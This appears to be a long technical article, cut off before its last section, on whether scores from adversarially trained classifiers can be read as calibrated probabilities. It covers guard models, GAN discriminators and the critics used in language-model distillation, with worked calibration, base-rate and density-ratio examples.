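# Whether adversarially trained classifiers can be read as calibrated probabilities

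## A classifier's score and the probability it seems to state

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Companies that run language models use classifiers to screen text. A harm classifier learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and a guard model is a harm classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs. The classifier gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a threshold at which the system blocks or flags the text. Some classifiers are trained against an opponent, which may be a generator that imitates real data or an attacker who looks for mistakes. Their scores also look like probabilities, and operators are tempted to treat them that way.

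Suppose a filter gives a chatbot's answer a score of 0.03, and the operator considers letting a harmful answer through fifty times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If 0.03 is the probability of harm, the expected loss is 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 for passing the answer and 0.97 for blocking it, so the operator should block it despite the low score. If only 3 in 1,000 answers with that score are harmful, the expected loss is 0.15 for passing the answer and almost 1 for blocking it, so the operator should let it through. The operator could not make this decision knowing only that the answer looks less harmful than most others.

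OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's free harm classifier, calls the classifier's score "confidence" and advises developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions. In the guide's sample output for a frame from a war film, the classifier flags violence, with a score of 0.860, but not graphic violence, with a score of 0.377. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes documentation that warns more directly that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", but the guide contains no such sentence.

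### Why anyone expects a probability

A neural network that sorts texts into two classes first computes a real number z, the logit, and then uses the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to turn it into a score q between 0 and 1. The sigmoid makes any real number look like a probability. A better reason to read q as one is the loss that training is designed to reduce, usually the log loss, also called cross-entropy. This loss is −log q for a harmful text (y = 1) and −log(1 − q) for a harmless one (y = 0), so a score near 0 on a harmful text gives a large loss.

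Now take all texts that look the same to the classifier, and let p be the share of them that is harmful. The expected log loss of the score q on these texts, and its slope, are

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

L′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the expected loss is lowest at q = p, the true conditional probability. With p = 0.03 and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.135 at a score of 0.03, 0.148 at 0.01 and 0.171 at 0.10. A loss with this property is called proper. Squared error, (y − q)², is also proper, but absolute error, |y − q|, is not, because its expected value, p + q(1 − 2p), is lowest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. A classifier trained on absolute error would learn to output 0 for a group of texts even if 40 in 100 of them were harmful.

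This argument assumes that the classifier can output any value for any input, but real classifiers are more constrained. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give a small counterexample with logistic regression, which passes a straight-line function of the input x through the sigmoid. Two classes are equally common, with negatives spread evenly over the interval from −3 to 1 and positives over the interval from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A sigmoid curve cannot follow these two steps, and the curve with the lowest log loss gives scores that differ markedly from the actual frequencies of positives. A constant score of 0.5 would match the frequency exactly, because half of all inputs are positive, but its log loss is higher, so training moves away from it.

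Finite training data can cause a different problem, overconfidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on a standard set of images. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the deep network's was well above it. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by pushing its scores further towards 0 and 1. In one of their runs, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on new images got worse. Błasiok and colleagues point out that many later networks are well calibrated without correction, and suggest that part of the reason is very large training sets, which make training loss nearly equal to loss on new data. Since some networks are well calibrated and others are not, a network's calibration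 has to be measured.

### Calibration and discrimination

The property to measure is calibration. A score s(X) for a label Y is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = q) = q

for every value q that the score takes; *TCE* (2023) credits the condition to Dawid (1982). Of the cases scored 0.2, one in five must be positive. The condition concerns groups. A single answer is either harmful or harmless, and no score strictly between 0 and 1 can agree with that one outcome.

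Discrimination is the ability to rank positive cases above negative ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. A forecaster can be perfect at either calibration or discrimination and still be poor at the other. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are harmful, so that the base rate, the share of positive cases in the population, is 0.03. A forecaster who scores every answer 0.03 is perfectly calibrated, since 3% of the answers with that score are harmful, but the scores don't help pick out the 30. A second forecaster scores every harmful answer 0.6 and every harmless one 0.4. This ranking is perfect and a threshold of 0.5 makes no errors, but the scores are badly calibrated because all the answers scored 0.6 are harmful and none of those scored 0.4 are. Discrimination is usually summarized by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random harmful answer outscores a random harmless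 one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for the first forecaster and 1 for the second.

Log loss measures calibration and ranking together. The constant forecaster's average loss is 0.135 and the perfect ranker's is 0.511, so a comparison by log loss alone would favour the forecaster that cannot filter anything. Replacing the ranker's 0.6 with 1 and its 0.4 with 0 reduces its loss to zero, but no such replacement improves a constant 0.03. Błasiok and colleagues turn this into an exact test of calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its scores lowers a strictly proper loss, meaning one minimised only by the true probability. Recalibration fits such a function on held-out labelled data to remove the loss that the test detects.

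### Reading a reliability diagram

Few predictions in a finite dataset share exactly the same score, so analysts group the scores into bins. The table shows ten invented predictions in four bins.

| Range of scores | Harmless answers | Harmful answers | Mean score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.03, 0.05, 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
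| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 to 1 | none | 0.90, 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of harmful cases in each bin against the bin's mean score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, apart from noise. Here the third point lies below the diagonal because its scores are too high, and the other three lie above it because theirs are too low. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between share and mean score, weighted by the number of cases in each bin: 0.4 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.142.

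That number depends on the bins. The same ten predictions give 0.114 with two bins of equal width and 0.082 with a single bin, because gaps in opposite directions cancel inside a wide bin. Giving each prediction its own bin raises the figure to 0.306. Chance also matters, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier will show some gap on any finite sample. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) therefore adds a band to the diagram that covers 90% of the curves expected from calibrated scores, and only departures from the band count as evidence of miscalibration. Checking low scores takes especially many labels. Even if a score of 0.03 is exactly right, an auditor who checks 100 answers with that score will find no harmful ones about one time in twenty.

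The weighting can also hide errors in the scores that matter most for filtering. If 98% of answers correctly get a score of 0.001, and the other 2% get 0.9 but only 30% of those are harmful, the ECE is only 0.012, even though the scores the operator acts on are 0.6 too high. Guo and colleagues list the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for settings where such a failure has serious consequences.

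Guo and colleagues compare accuracy with the network's confidence in whichever class it predicts, rather than using the probability of a fixed class such as "harmful". A harm score of 0.1 therefore counts as a confidence of 0.9 in "harmless" and shares a bin with harm scores of 0.9. Suppose two equally large groups of answers have harm scores of 0.1 and 0.9, and that none of the first group and 80% of the second are harmful. Average accuracy and confidence are both 90%, so the ECE for confidence is zero, even though both harm scores are wrong by 0.1. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also uses the confidence version.

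### The same scores in another population

Calibration is defined over a population of cases, so a classifier can lose it when the population changes, even if the classifier stays the same. For example, a harm classifier might be calibrated on a test set in which half the texts are harmful, then used on live traffic in which 1 text in 1,000 is. Suppose that harmful texts look the same in both settings and harmless texts do too, so only the mix differs. On the test set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is harmful. In live traffic, the odds for the same score are 999 times smaller, so the probability of harm is about 0.9%. For the answer scored 0.03, it is about 3 in 100,000.

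Someone who knows both base rates can use odds arithmetic to correct for this kind of shift, but not for a change in the texts themselves. Such changes are large in practice. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.0% for Llama-Guard, a widely used guard model, on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another.

Even for a fixed population, whether a score is calibrated can depend on whether we check it overall or within subgroups. Suppose half of the answers scored 0.03 concern programming and half concern medicine, and that 1% of the programming answers and 5% of the medical answers are harmful. The score is then calibrated overall, but too high for programming and too low for medicine. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a "grouping diagram" that splits each bin to show errors that cancel in this way. The diagram requires the features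 of each case as well as the scores, and few people use it.

### Three procedures called adversarial training

An opponent is a further way for the population to change, and here the vocabulary misleads, because "adversarial training" names at least three procedures.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes two networks trained in alternation. A discriminator learns to tell real examples from a generator's outputs, and the generator learns to make the discriminator err. The discriminator's objective is log loss with the sign reversed, so the algebra above applies and its ideal output is a true conditional probability. However, this is the probability that an example is real, and an engineer chooses the base rate of real examples. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016) note in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* that most formulations set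 this rate to one half. The population of examples also changes during training, because each generator update alters what the discriminator receives next.

Developers of harm classifiers also use the term "adversarial training" for a different method. People or programs search for harmful texts that the classifier scores low and harmless texts that it scores high. The developers label these texts, add them to the training data and retrain the classifier. The classifier still predicts whether a text is harmful, but hard and deceptive cases now make up a much larger share of its training data than of ordinary traffic.

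The remaining procedure comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters, L for the loss and S for the set of permitted alterations δ. For each training example an attack looks for the alteration with the highest loss, and training then lowers the loss at that altered point. It can work well against the attack in question. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Protection against other attacks is less certain: *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that training against attacks that take a single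 step leaves models weaker against attacks that take many.

Minimizing this worst-case loss may not determine a unique probability for unaltered inputs, even when L is log loss. For example, if all positives are at 0, an equal number of negatives are at 1, and the attacker can move any input by up to 0.6, then the attacker can move both classes into the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, where the best score is 0.5. A classifier that outputs 0.5 there has the same worst-case loss whether it gives the unaltered points scores of 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.6 and 0.4, as long as its scores do not rise as the input goes from 0 to 1. The true probabilities at those points are 1 and 0, so only the first pair of scores is close to correct.

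The operator with the score of 0.03 therefore has three questions for whoever built the filter. The first is whether the score is the probability that the answer is harmful under the operator's policy or the probability that it resembles a generator's output. The second is whether that probability applies to the developer's test set or to the traffic that the filter now screens. The third is whether it applies to people who have learned which answers score 0.03, since a frequency measured on ordinary users may not hold for them.

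## What an ideal discriminator estimates

A discriminator's score concerns where an example came from. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out what that score would be if training succeeded completely. Let p(x) be the density of real examples at x and q(x) the density of the generator's outputs. For text, both are ordinary probabilities of a string x. The discriminator D receives real and generated examples in equal numbers, and training maximises

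V(D) = Σ [ p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) ]

where the sum runs over every possible x. If training can set D at one x without changing it anywhere else, it can maximise the sum one x at a time. The slope of a single term is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is positive for small D, negative for large D, and zero at

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

An ideal discriminator's score D(x) is the share of real examples among all training examples at x, so it is a calibrated probability for the training mixture. If that mixture is half real and half generated, dividing D by 1 − D gives the density ratio p(x)/q(x), which is how many times as likely x is among real examples as among the generator's outputs. The logit is the logarithm of that ratio.

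Suppose people and a language model each answer a question with A, B or C, in the proportions in this table. The last column is for a later change in the traffic.

| Answer | Share of human answers | Share of model answers | Density ratio | D with equal classes | Probability of human if 95% of traffic is from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.073 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.039 |
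| C | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

Suppose a training set has 1,000 human and 1,000 model answers, and 600 of the human answers and 400 of the model answers are of kind A. An ideal discriminator scores A answers 0.6, because 60% of them are human. Answers of kind C score 0.09 because the model gives them ten times as often as people do. The score depends only on the ratio of the two frequencies, so an answer that is equally common in both populations scores 0.5 whether it makes up half of each or a thousandth.

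### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes a discriminator of unlimited capacity. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) sets the problem as an exercise in which D takes an independent value at every x. In a real network, changing the score of one text also changes the scores of others. The derivation also uses exact averages over p and q, which would require unlimited data, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that fully optimising D on a finite dataset would overfit. For these reasons among others, a trained discriminator can miss the ideal ratio.

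The two distributions also have to overlap for the ratio to be informative. Where people produce a text and the generator never does, D is 1 and the ratio is infinite. Where neither produces it, both terms of the sum are zero whatever the score. A filter's score for a new kind of output therefore depends on how its network extrapolates, even if training was perfect.

Finally, the formula holds for one fixed generator. Suppose further training shifts the model in the table toward A, which scores well, and its shares become 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. The ideal scores for A, B and C become 0.43, 0.67 and 0.50. B now ranks above A, and C has risen from 0.09 to 0.50, although the human answers have not changed. Goodfellow and colleagues alternate between k updates of the discriminator and one of the generator, and expect D to stay near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly. Their experiments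 used k = 1, which requires the least computation.

### Other class shares

Equal classes are a training convention, and live traffic need not follow it. If a share π of examples is real, the probability that an example at x is real has the odds

π/(1 − π) × p(x)/q(x)

With equal classes, the first factor is 1. When 95% of the traffic comes from the model, the factor is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so the odds that an answer of kind A is human fall from 1.5 to 0.079, and the probability falls to 0.073. Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 answers, 30 human ones and 380 model ones are of kind A, and 30/410 is 0.073.

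The ranking of the three answers does not change, but a discriminator that kept its old scores would be badly calibrated. Its average score on this traffic would be 0.47, while only 5% of the answers are human. Multiplying the odds D/(1 − D) by 1/19 corrects this exactly, but only if the share used in training was one half, which is not always the case. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan cite work in which the best value of π depended on whether the generator was meant to fit one mode of the data or cover all of them. The scores in such a system reflect a base rate that was chosen to help train the generator.

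### At equilibrium the score is one half

Goodfellow and colleagues next ask which generator does best against an ideal discriminator. Substituting the formula for D into V gives

−log 4 + 2 × JSD(p, q)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The generator tries to make this value small, and the minimum is at q = p, where D(x) = 1/2 for every x.

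At that point the discriminator is perfectly calibrated, since half of the training examples at every x are real. But it has become the constant forecaster, which gives every example the same probability, so its log loss is log 2, or 0.693, and the area under its ROC curve is 0.5. An ideal discriminator does only slightly better on the three answers in the table, before the generator has adapted, with an average log loss of 0.658 and an area under the curve of 0.62. A low calibration error late in training is therefore no evidence that a discriminator can distinguish real examples from generated ones.

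*Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) explains why the discriminator's scores have to become flat. The generator's only training signal comes from the discriminator. If the discriminator still scored some examples above others once the generator's distribution q equalled the data distribution p, the generator would produce more of the high-scoring examples and q would move away from p. So q can stay equal to p only if all the scores are equal.

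### Two ways to keep information in the discriminator

One remedy is available when an engineer can compute the generator's density. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, put the known q(x) into the discriminator and let the network learn only the other density:

D(x) = p̂(x) / (p̂(x) + q(x)), with p̂(x) = exp(−c(x)) / Z

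The network learns the cost c(x), and Z is a constant that makes p̂ sum to 1. The only change to the architecture is subtracting log q(x) from the input to the sigmoid. The discriminator is optimal when p̂ = p, for any generator.

For answer B, log p is log 0.39, or −0.94. When the model gives B half the time, the logit is −0.94 + 0.69 = −0.25 and the score is 0.44. When the model's share of B drops to 0.19, the logit rises to −0.94 + 1.66 = 0.72 and the score to 0.67, but the learned part, c, stays at −0.94. At equilibrium the complete score is 1/2, as before, and the engineer can still read the density of human answers from c.

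Finn and colleagues were working on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the costs behind a person's behaviour from demonstrations. They prove that this form of adversarial training is equivalent to guided cost learning, an existing algorithm for that task. They contrast it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses an ordinary discriminator that leaves the cost implicit and that users discard after training. A language model meets the requirement of a known q because it can compute its own probability for any string. Finn and colleagues suggest such models as a direction for later work.

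Dai and colleagues change the game itself, by giving the generator a second training signal. Their discriminator assigns each example a cost c(x), and the objective is

max over c, min over q: E_q[c(x)] − E_p[c(x)] + K(q)

where E_q and E_p are averages over generated and real examples. In the main version, K is the negative entropy of the generator's distribution, so the generator gains by spreading its outputs widely. For a given c, the generator's best distribution is proportional to exp(−c(x)). This matches the data only if c(x) equals −log p(x) plus a constant, and that is the cost at the optimum. For A, B and C the costs would be 0.51, 0.94 and 4.61, plus the same unknown constant. With no K the cost is the same for every example that occurs in the data.

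Adding K to the original game would not help, because the ideal discriminator would still depend only on p/q and would be constant when p and q are equal. Even in the new game, the theory only partly determines the cost of examples that never occur in the data.

The experimental results match this analysis where the entropy approximation is good. On two-dimensional synthetic data, the discriminators of an ordinary adversarial network and of a version without K were flat across the data, while those of both versions with an entropy term recovered some of its density. On a mixture of two clusters with weights 0.9 and 0.1, one approximation recovered the weights closely, but the other assigned the lower cost to the rarer cluster. Dai and colleagues also ranked 1,000 images of the handwritten digit 1, half real and half generated. The best-ranked images looked like the average 1, and the worst-ranked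 were strongly slanted or unusually thick or thin.

"Calibrating" in their title thus means recovering a density up to a constant, which differs from matching observed frequencies. Such a cost measures how typical an example is of human work. An eccentric human answer can get a worse score than an ordinary generated one, and the score does not give the probability that a person wrote either.

### Losses whose ideal score is not a probability

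Many adversarial systems use a loss other than log loss, which changes the ideal score. These are the ideal scores for the same three answers.

| Loss | What the ideal score is | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Probability of human, equal classes | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| f-GAN with the KL divergence | 1 + log of the density ratio | 1.41 | 0.75 | −1.30 |
| Hinge loss | Which density is larger | 1 | −1 | −1 |
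| Wasserstein critic, with A, B and C at positions 0, 1 and 3 | A height that depends on distances, plus a constant | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Loss on pairs | Log of the density ratio, plus a constant | 0.41 + c | −0.25 + c | −2.30 + c |

*f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) shows that the original game belongs to a larger family. Each member uses a convex function f to measure the difference between p and q, and the ideal score is f′(p/q), the slope of f at the density ratio. For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, f(u) = u log u and the slope is 1 + log u, so a score of 0.75 means a ratio of exp(−0.25), or 0.78, and a probability of 0.44. Scores can be converted this way whenever the slope of f rises strictly with the ratio. If f has straight pieces, different ratios share a score, so the score doesn't always determine the ratio.

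The hinge loss, which is common in adversarial training for images, has this defect in an extreme form. For a score s, the loss is max(0, 1 − s) on a real example and max(0, 1 + s) on a generated one. Between −1 and 1 the expected loss at x is p + q + s(q − p), which is linear in s, so the best score is 1 if p is larger and −1 if q is larger. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan list the hinge loss as a proper scoring rule, treating s as a logit. By this calculation it is not proper, because a sigmoid turns 1 and −1 into 0.73 and 0.27 whatever the true probabilities are.

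*Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries* (2018) proves a similar result for a class of losses whose ideal discriminator outputs 1 where real examples are denser and 0 where generated ones are. Dai and colleagues find the same for the margin loss of an earlier energy-based network. Recalibration can turn such scores into calibrated probabilities, but it cannot recover differences between examples that received the same score. In the example, it would map 1 to 0.60 and −1 to 0.40, the share of human answers among B and C combined. B and C would both get 0.40, although their true probabilities are 0.44 and 0.09.

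A Wasserstein critic maximises the difference between its average score on real examples and its average score on generated ones, under a limit on how steeply the score may change between inputs. Suppose the limit is one unit of score per unit of distance, and A, B and C lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line. The critic maximises 0.20 c(A) − 0.11 c(B) − 0.09 c(C), and the best scores are 0, −1 and −3. If C lay at 10 instead, its score would be −10, even though every share stayed the same. The score depends on how the engineer measures distance, and applying a sigmoid to it would not give a probability. When p equals q, every permitted critic does equally well. Dai and colleagues likewise observe that the gap in expected cost alone does not determine the ideal discriminator.

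Losses on pairs keep more information. The discriminator sees a real and a generated answer to the same prompt, and the loss is −log σ(r(real) − r(generated)), where r is the score and σ the sigmoid. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal score is

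r(x, y) = log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] + c(x)

for a prompt x and an answer y. Their proof takes two answers i and j at a time. The real answer is i and the generated one j with probability p(i)q(j), and the other way round with probability p(j)q(i). The loss for that pair is lowest when the difference in scores equals the log of the odds between these two cases. The log ratio satisfies this for all pairs at once, and adding a constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged.

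The difference between two scores can therefore be read as a probability. If a person wrote one of two answers and the model wrote the other, and the answers are of kinds A and C, the probability that the person wrote A is σ(0.41 + 2.30), or 0.94. A single score can't be read this way because it depends on c. With c = 5, a sigmoid would turn the scores of the three answers into 0.996, 0.991 and 0.937. Since c may differ from prompt to prompt, a fixed threshold on r also means different things for different prompts.

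In principle, an engineer can find the constant c for a prompt by averaging exp(r) over many generated answers, which estimates exp(c). This works because the density ratio averages 1 over the generator's own answers if the generator can produce every answer that people give: 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The estimate needs a nearly ideal discriminator, and it can be poor if a few rare answers have very large ratios.

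### Recent discriminators for language models

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models against discriminators, either to imitate people or to copy a stronger model. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses log loss, so the ideal discriminator outputs a probability, but one based on features extracted from an output, which may not include the whole text. For bug fixes, the features are the code without the model's reasoning. For stories, they are a compressed description, so two stories with the same description get the same score even if their prose is very different.

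Damani and colleagues reward the generator with this score if its output passes a correctness check, and with 0 otherwise. They point out that the only model outputs needed to train the discriminator are then those that pass. A discriminator trained that way estimates the probability that a person produced these features, assuming they come from an equal mixture of human examples and passing model outputs. Its score has no defined meaning for an output that fails the check.

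*Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) asks a language model whether an example is "Real" or "Fake", rescales the probabilities of those two words to sum to 1, and uses the rescaled probability of "Real" as the score. If the model gives "Real" a probability of 0.03 and "Fake" 0.01, the score is 0.75. Only training on a proper loss pushes the score toward the share of real examples, although rescaling alone makes it look like a probability.

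In imitation learning for control tasks, the reward may also be a transformed discriminator score. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes discriminators trained on log loss whose logits approximate the log density ratio between an expert's actions and the learner's. GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's score, while the AIRL method uses the logit itself. For a score of 0.60, these rewards are 0.92 and 0.41. Inverting the formula recovers the score from either reward, but neither reward is itself a probability.

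Work on imitating a stronger model favours losses that compare pairs of answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a smaller "student" model to imitate GPT-5-Chat, the "teacher", using only the teacher's text. It compares the Bradley–Terry loss with cross-entropy on a 3-billion-parameter student, with GPT-4o as judge. The Bradley–Terry student scored 48.9 on the main test set and averaged 47.9 on the others, while the cross-entropy student scored 47.9 and 46.4. In this one comparison, cross-entropy trained the weaker student, although its ideal score is a probability. The Bradley–Terry loss determines scores only up to an added constant, but this doesn't affect these systems. Their training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels.

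*GLARE* (2026), which forecasts social dynamics, extends the comparison by setting one real response against several from the current model. The probability that a candidate is the real one is proportional to its density ratio, so the ideal score is again the log of that ratio plus a constant.

These discriminators do not necessarily come close to the flat equilibrium. When Ma and colleagues ran Ye and colleagues' method, the discriminator in one run scored the teacher's response above the student's in 89% of fresh pairs on average, where equilibrium would give 50%. Ma and colleagues also change what the score estimates by filling half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier versions of the student, so that q becomes a blend of past and present students. In their example, a teacher gives two kinds of response with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the current student gives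 them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The ideal difference in scores is log 16, or 2.77. If past students gave each response half the time, the blend is 0.35 and 0.65, and the difference drops to 2.01. This steadier target improved the student in their tests, but the score no longer gives the odds for the current student.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, began with a critic that labels an answer "expert" or "policy" (the model in training) and receives a reward of 1 for the right label. If the true probability of "expert" is P and the critic says "expert" with probability s, its expected reward is sP + (1 − s)(1 − P). This equals 1 minus the expected absolute error, which is smallest when s is 0 or 1, so the critic's confidence does not estimate P. A penalty that keeps the model near its starting point can shift s from these values. Cai and colleagues also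 report that at equilibrium the critic can only guess, and its random labels make training unstable.

Their final version shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer together and lets it declare a tie for a partial reward t. If the critic assigns probability P to the first answer being the expert's, naming the first earns P on average, naming the second earns 1 − P, and a tie earns t. For t above one half, a tie is the best choice whenever P lies between 1 − t and t, so an ideal critic's label gives only a range for P. Suppose t = 0.7. If the expert gave A and the policy gave C, P is 0.94, and an ideal critic would pick out the expert's answer. It would declare a tie between A and B, where P is 0.66.

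## Why trained discriminators miss the ideal ratio

The formula D = p/(p + q) assumes exact averages over both distributions, a network that can give any score to any example, and a fixed generator. Real training violates all three assumptions. Some violations leave the scores miscalibrated, while others leave them calibrated but far from the ideal ratio.

### A finite set of real examples

A generator can produce unlimited new examples, but the collection of real ones is fixed. Suppose that collection holds 1,000 long texts, all different. The generator will almost never reproduce one of them word for word, so each text is labeled real every time it appears in training. Training loss is therefore lowest when the discriminator gives each of these texts a score of 1, regardless of p/(p + q). *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) calls a discriminator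 fitted to such a dataset "empirical" to distinguish it from the theoretical optimum.

Even a perfect generator would not remove the problem. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) compare a Gaussian distribution with a finite sample drawn from it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two is log 2, its maximum, because a discriminator with unlimited capacity can score the sampled points 1 and everything else 0.

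Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, looked for this kind of memorisation in BigGAN, a large adversarial network for images. During training on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the discriminator's loss fell towards zero. Its accuracy was above 98% on its training images but between 50% and 55% on ImageNet's validation images, which it had never seen, whichever form of regularisation they used. They conclude that the discriminator memorises the training set. They do not count this as a defect, since its role is to "distill the training data and provide a useful learning signal" for the generator, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the discriminator's score to new images.

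The forum post *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* presents the result as puzzling, because a discriminator that accepted only memorised images would reject every unseen photograph, and its validation accuracy should then be close to 0%, not 50%. One commenter replied that 50% is what coin flips would achieve, and that 0% would be as informative as 100%, because anyone could reverse the verdicts. The poster accepted this but still found it odd that half of the unseen photographs passed, and tentatively suggested that the network behaves "nonsensically" on anything outside the training set and the generator's outputs.

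Part of the dispute is about what the percentage measures. The test Brock and colleagues describe uses only real images, so whether 50% is chance level depends on how many generated images the discriminator accepts as real. Suppose it accepts half of the unseen photographs and 2% of the generated images. In an equal mixture, 96% of the images it classifies as real are real, as are 34% of those it classifies as generated. These classifications are badly calibrated but still informative. If it accepts half of the generated images too, they carry no information. If the figure were instead an average over equal numbers of unseen photographs and generated images, a discriminator that rejected all of them would score 50%, which would be consistent with pure memorisation.

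Memorisation may not fully explain how these networks behave. BigGAN was also stable when Brock and colleagues trained it on JFT-300M, a dataset of about 300 million images. Gwern, a writer who took part in the forum discussion, calculated that 500,000 training steps of 2,048 images each would cover the dataset only about 3.4 times, which leaves little opportunity to memorise individual images. Nobody in the discussion knew of a validation test for that model.

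Other work supports the general finding. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) trained the same kind of network on smaller and smaller subsets of two image collections. At first the discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlapped. They then drifted apart, and accuracy on separate validation images dropped. With less data, the quality of the generated images began to fall sooner. A survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), describes a measure of this overfitting that compares three average scores:

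r = (training score − validation score) / (training score − generated score)

The value of r is 0 if unseen real images score like the training images and 1 if they score like generated images. If training images scored 1, generated images scored −1, and half the unseen images got each score, r would be 0.5.

Randomly distorting the images before they reach the discriminator, known as augmentation, makes them harder to memorise. According to the survey, a method that adjusts the strength of the distortion to the measured overfitting eliminated overfitting even on small datasets. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) found that a discriminator still overfitted with another form of augmentation, and that building the discriminator on features from a pretrained vision model made it more accurate on unseen real images.

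### Distributions that barely overlap

Unlimited data would not guarantee moderate scores. An image generator typically turns a short list of random numbers into a much longer list of pixel values. BigGAN's baseline turns 128 random numbers into 49,152 values, which make up an image of 128 × 128 pixels in three colours. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that the outputs of such a network lie on surfaces with no more dimensions than the input, so they occupy zero volume in the space of possible images. It also cites evidence that real images lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

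Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any stretch. Similarly, two curves drawn on paper usually cross only at isolated points, so a point chosen at random on one curve has no chance of being a crossing. Arjovsky and Bottou show that under these conditions some discriminator scores every real image 1 and every generated image 0, apart from a set of probability zero. A generated image can therefore score 0 even if nobody can see how it differs from a photograph. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions is log 2 however close together the surfaces lie.

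They also trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. In each case the discriminator's error fell quickly towards zero, and its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps, even though the generator trained for 25 passes produced very good images. A discriminator that memorised the training photographs could show a similar fall in error, but 50 steps are probably too few for that, because it would not yet have seen many of the photographs.

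These extreme scores are perfectly calibrated if every image scored 1 is real and every image scored 0 is generated, because they then match the frequencies exactly. However, they give no indication of degree, and the theory does not determine the scores between the two surfaces.

One remedy is to add random noise to both real and generated images so that their distributions overlap. But the ideal score then depends on the amount of noise. For example, if every real example is the number 0 and every generated one is 0.1, the ideal score at 0 is 1 without noise, 0.62 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 0.501 with standard deviation 1. The last two scores are correct probabilities for the noisy examples, but not for the original ones. Arjovsky and Bottou similarly point out that the divergence between the noisy distributions depends on the noise, so it isn't an intrinsic measure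 of how similar the original distributions are.

Text is different because it is discrete and a language model normally gives every string nonzero probability. So the ratio p/q is finite for any string people write, but it can still be very large.

### A discriminator with limited capacity

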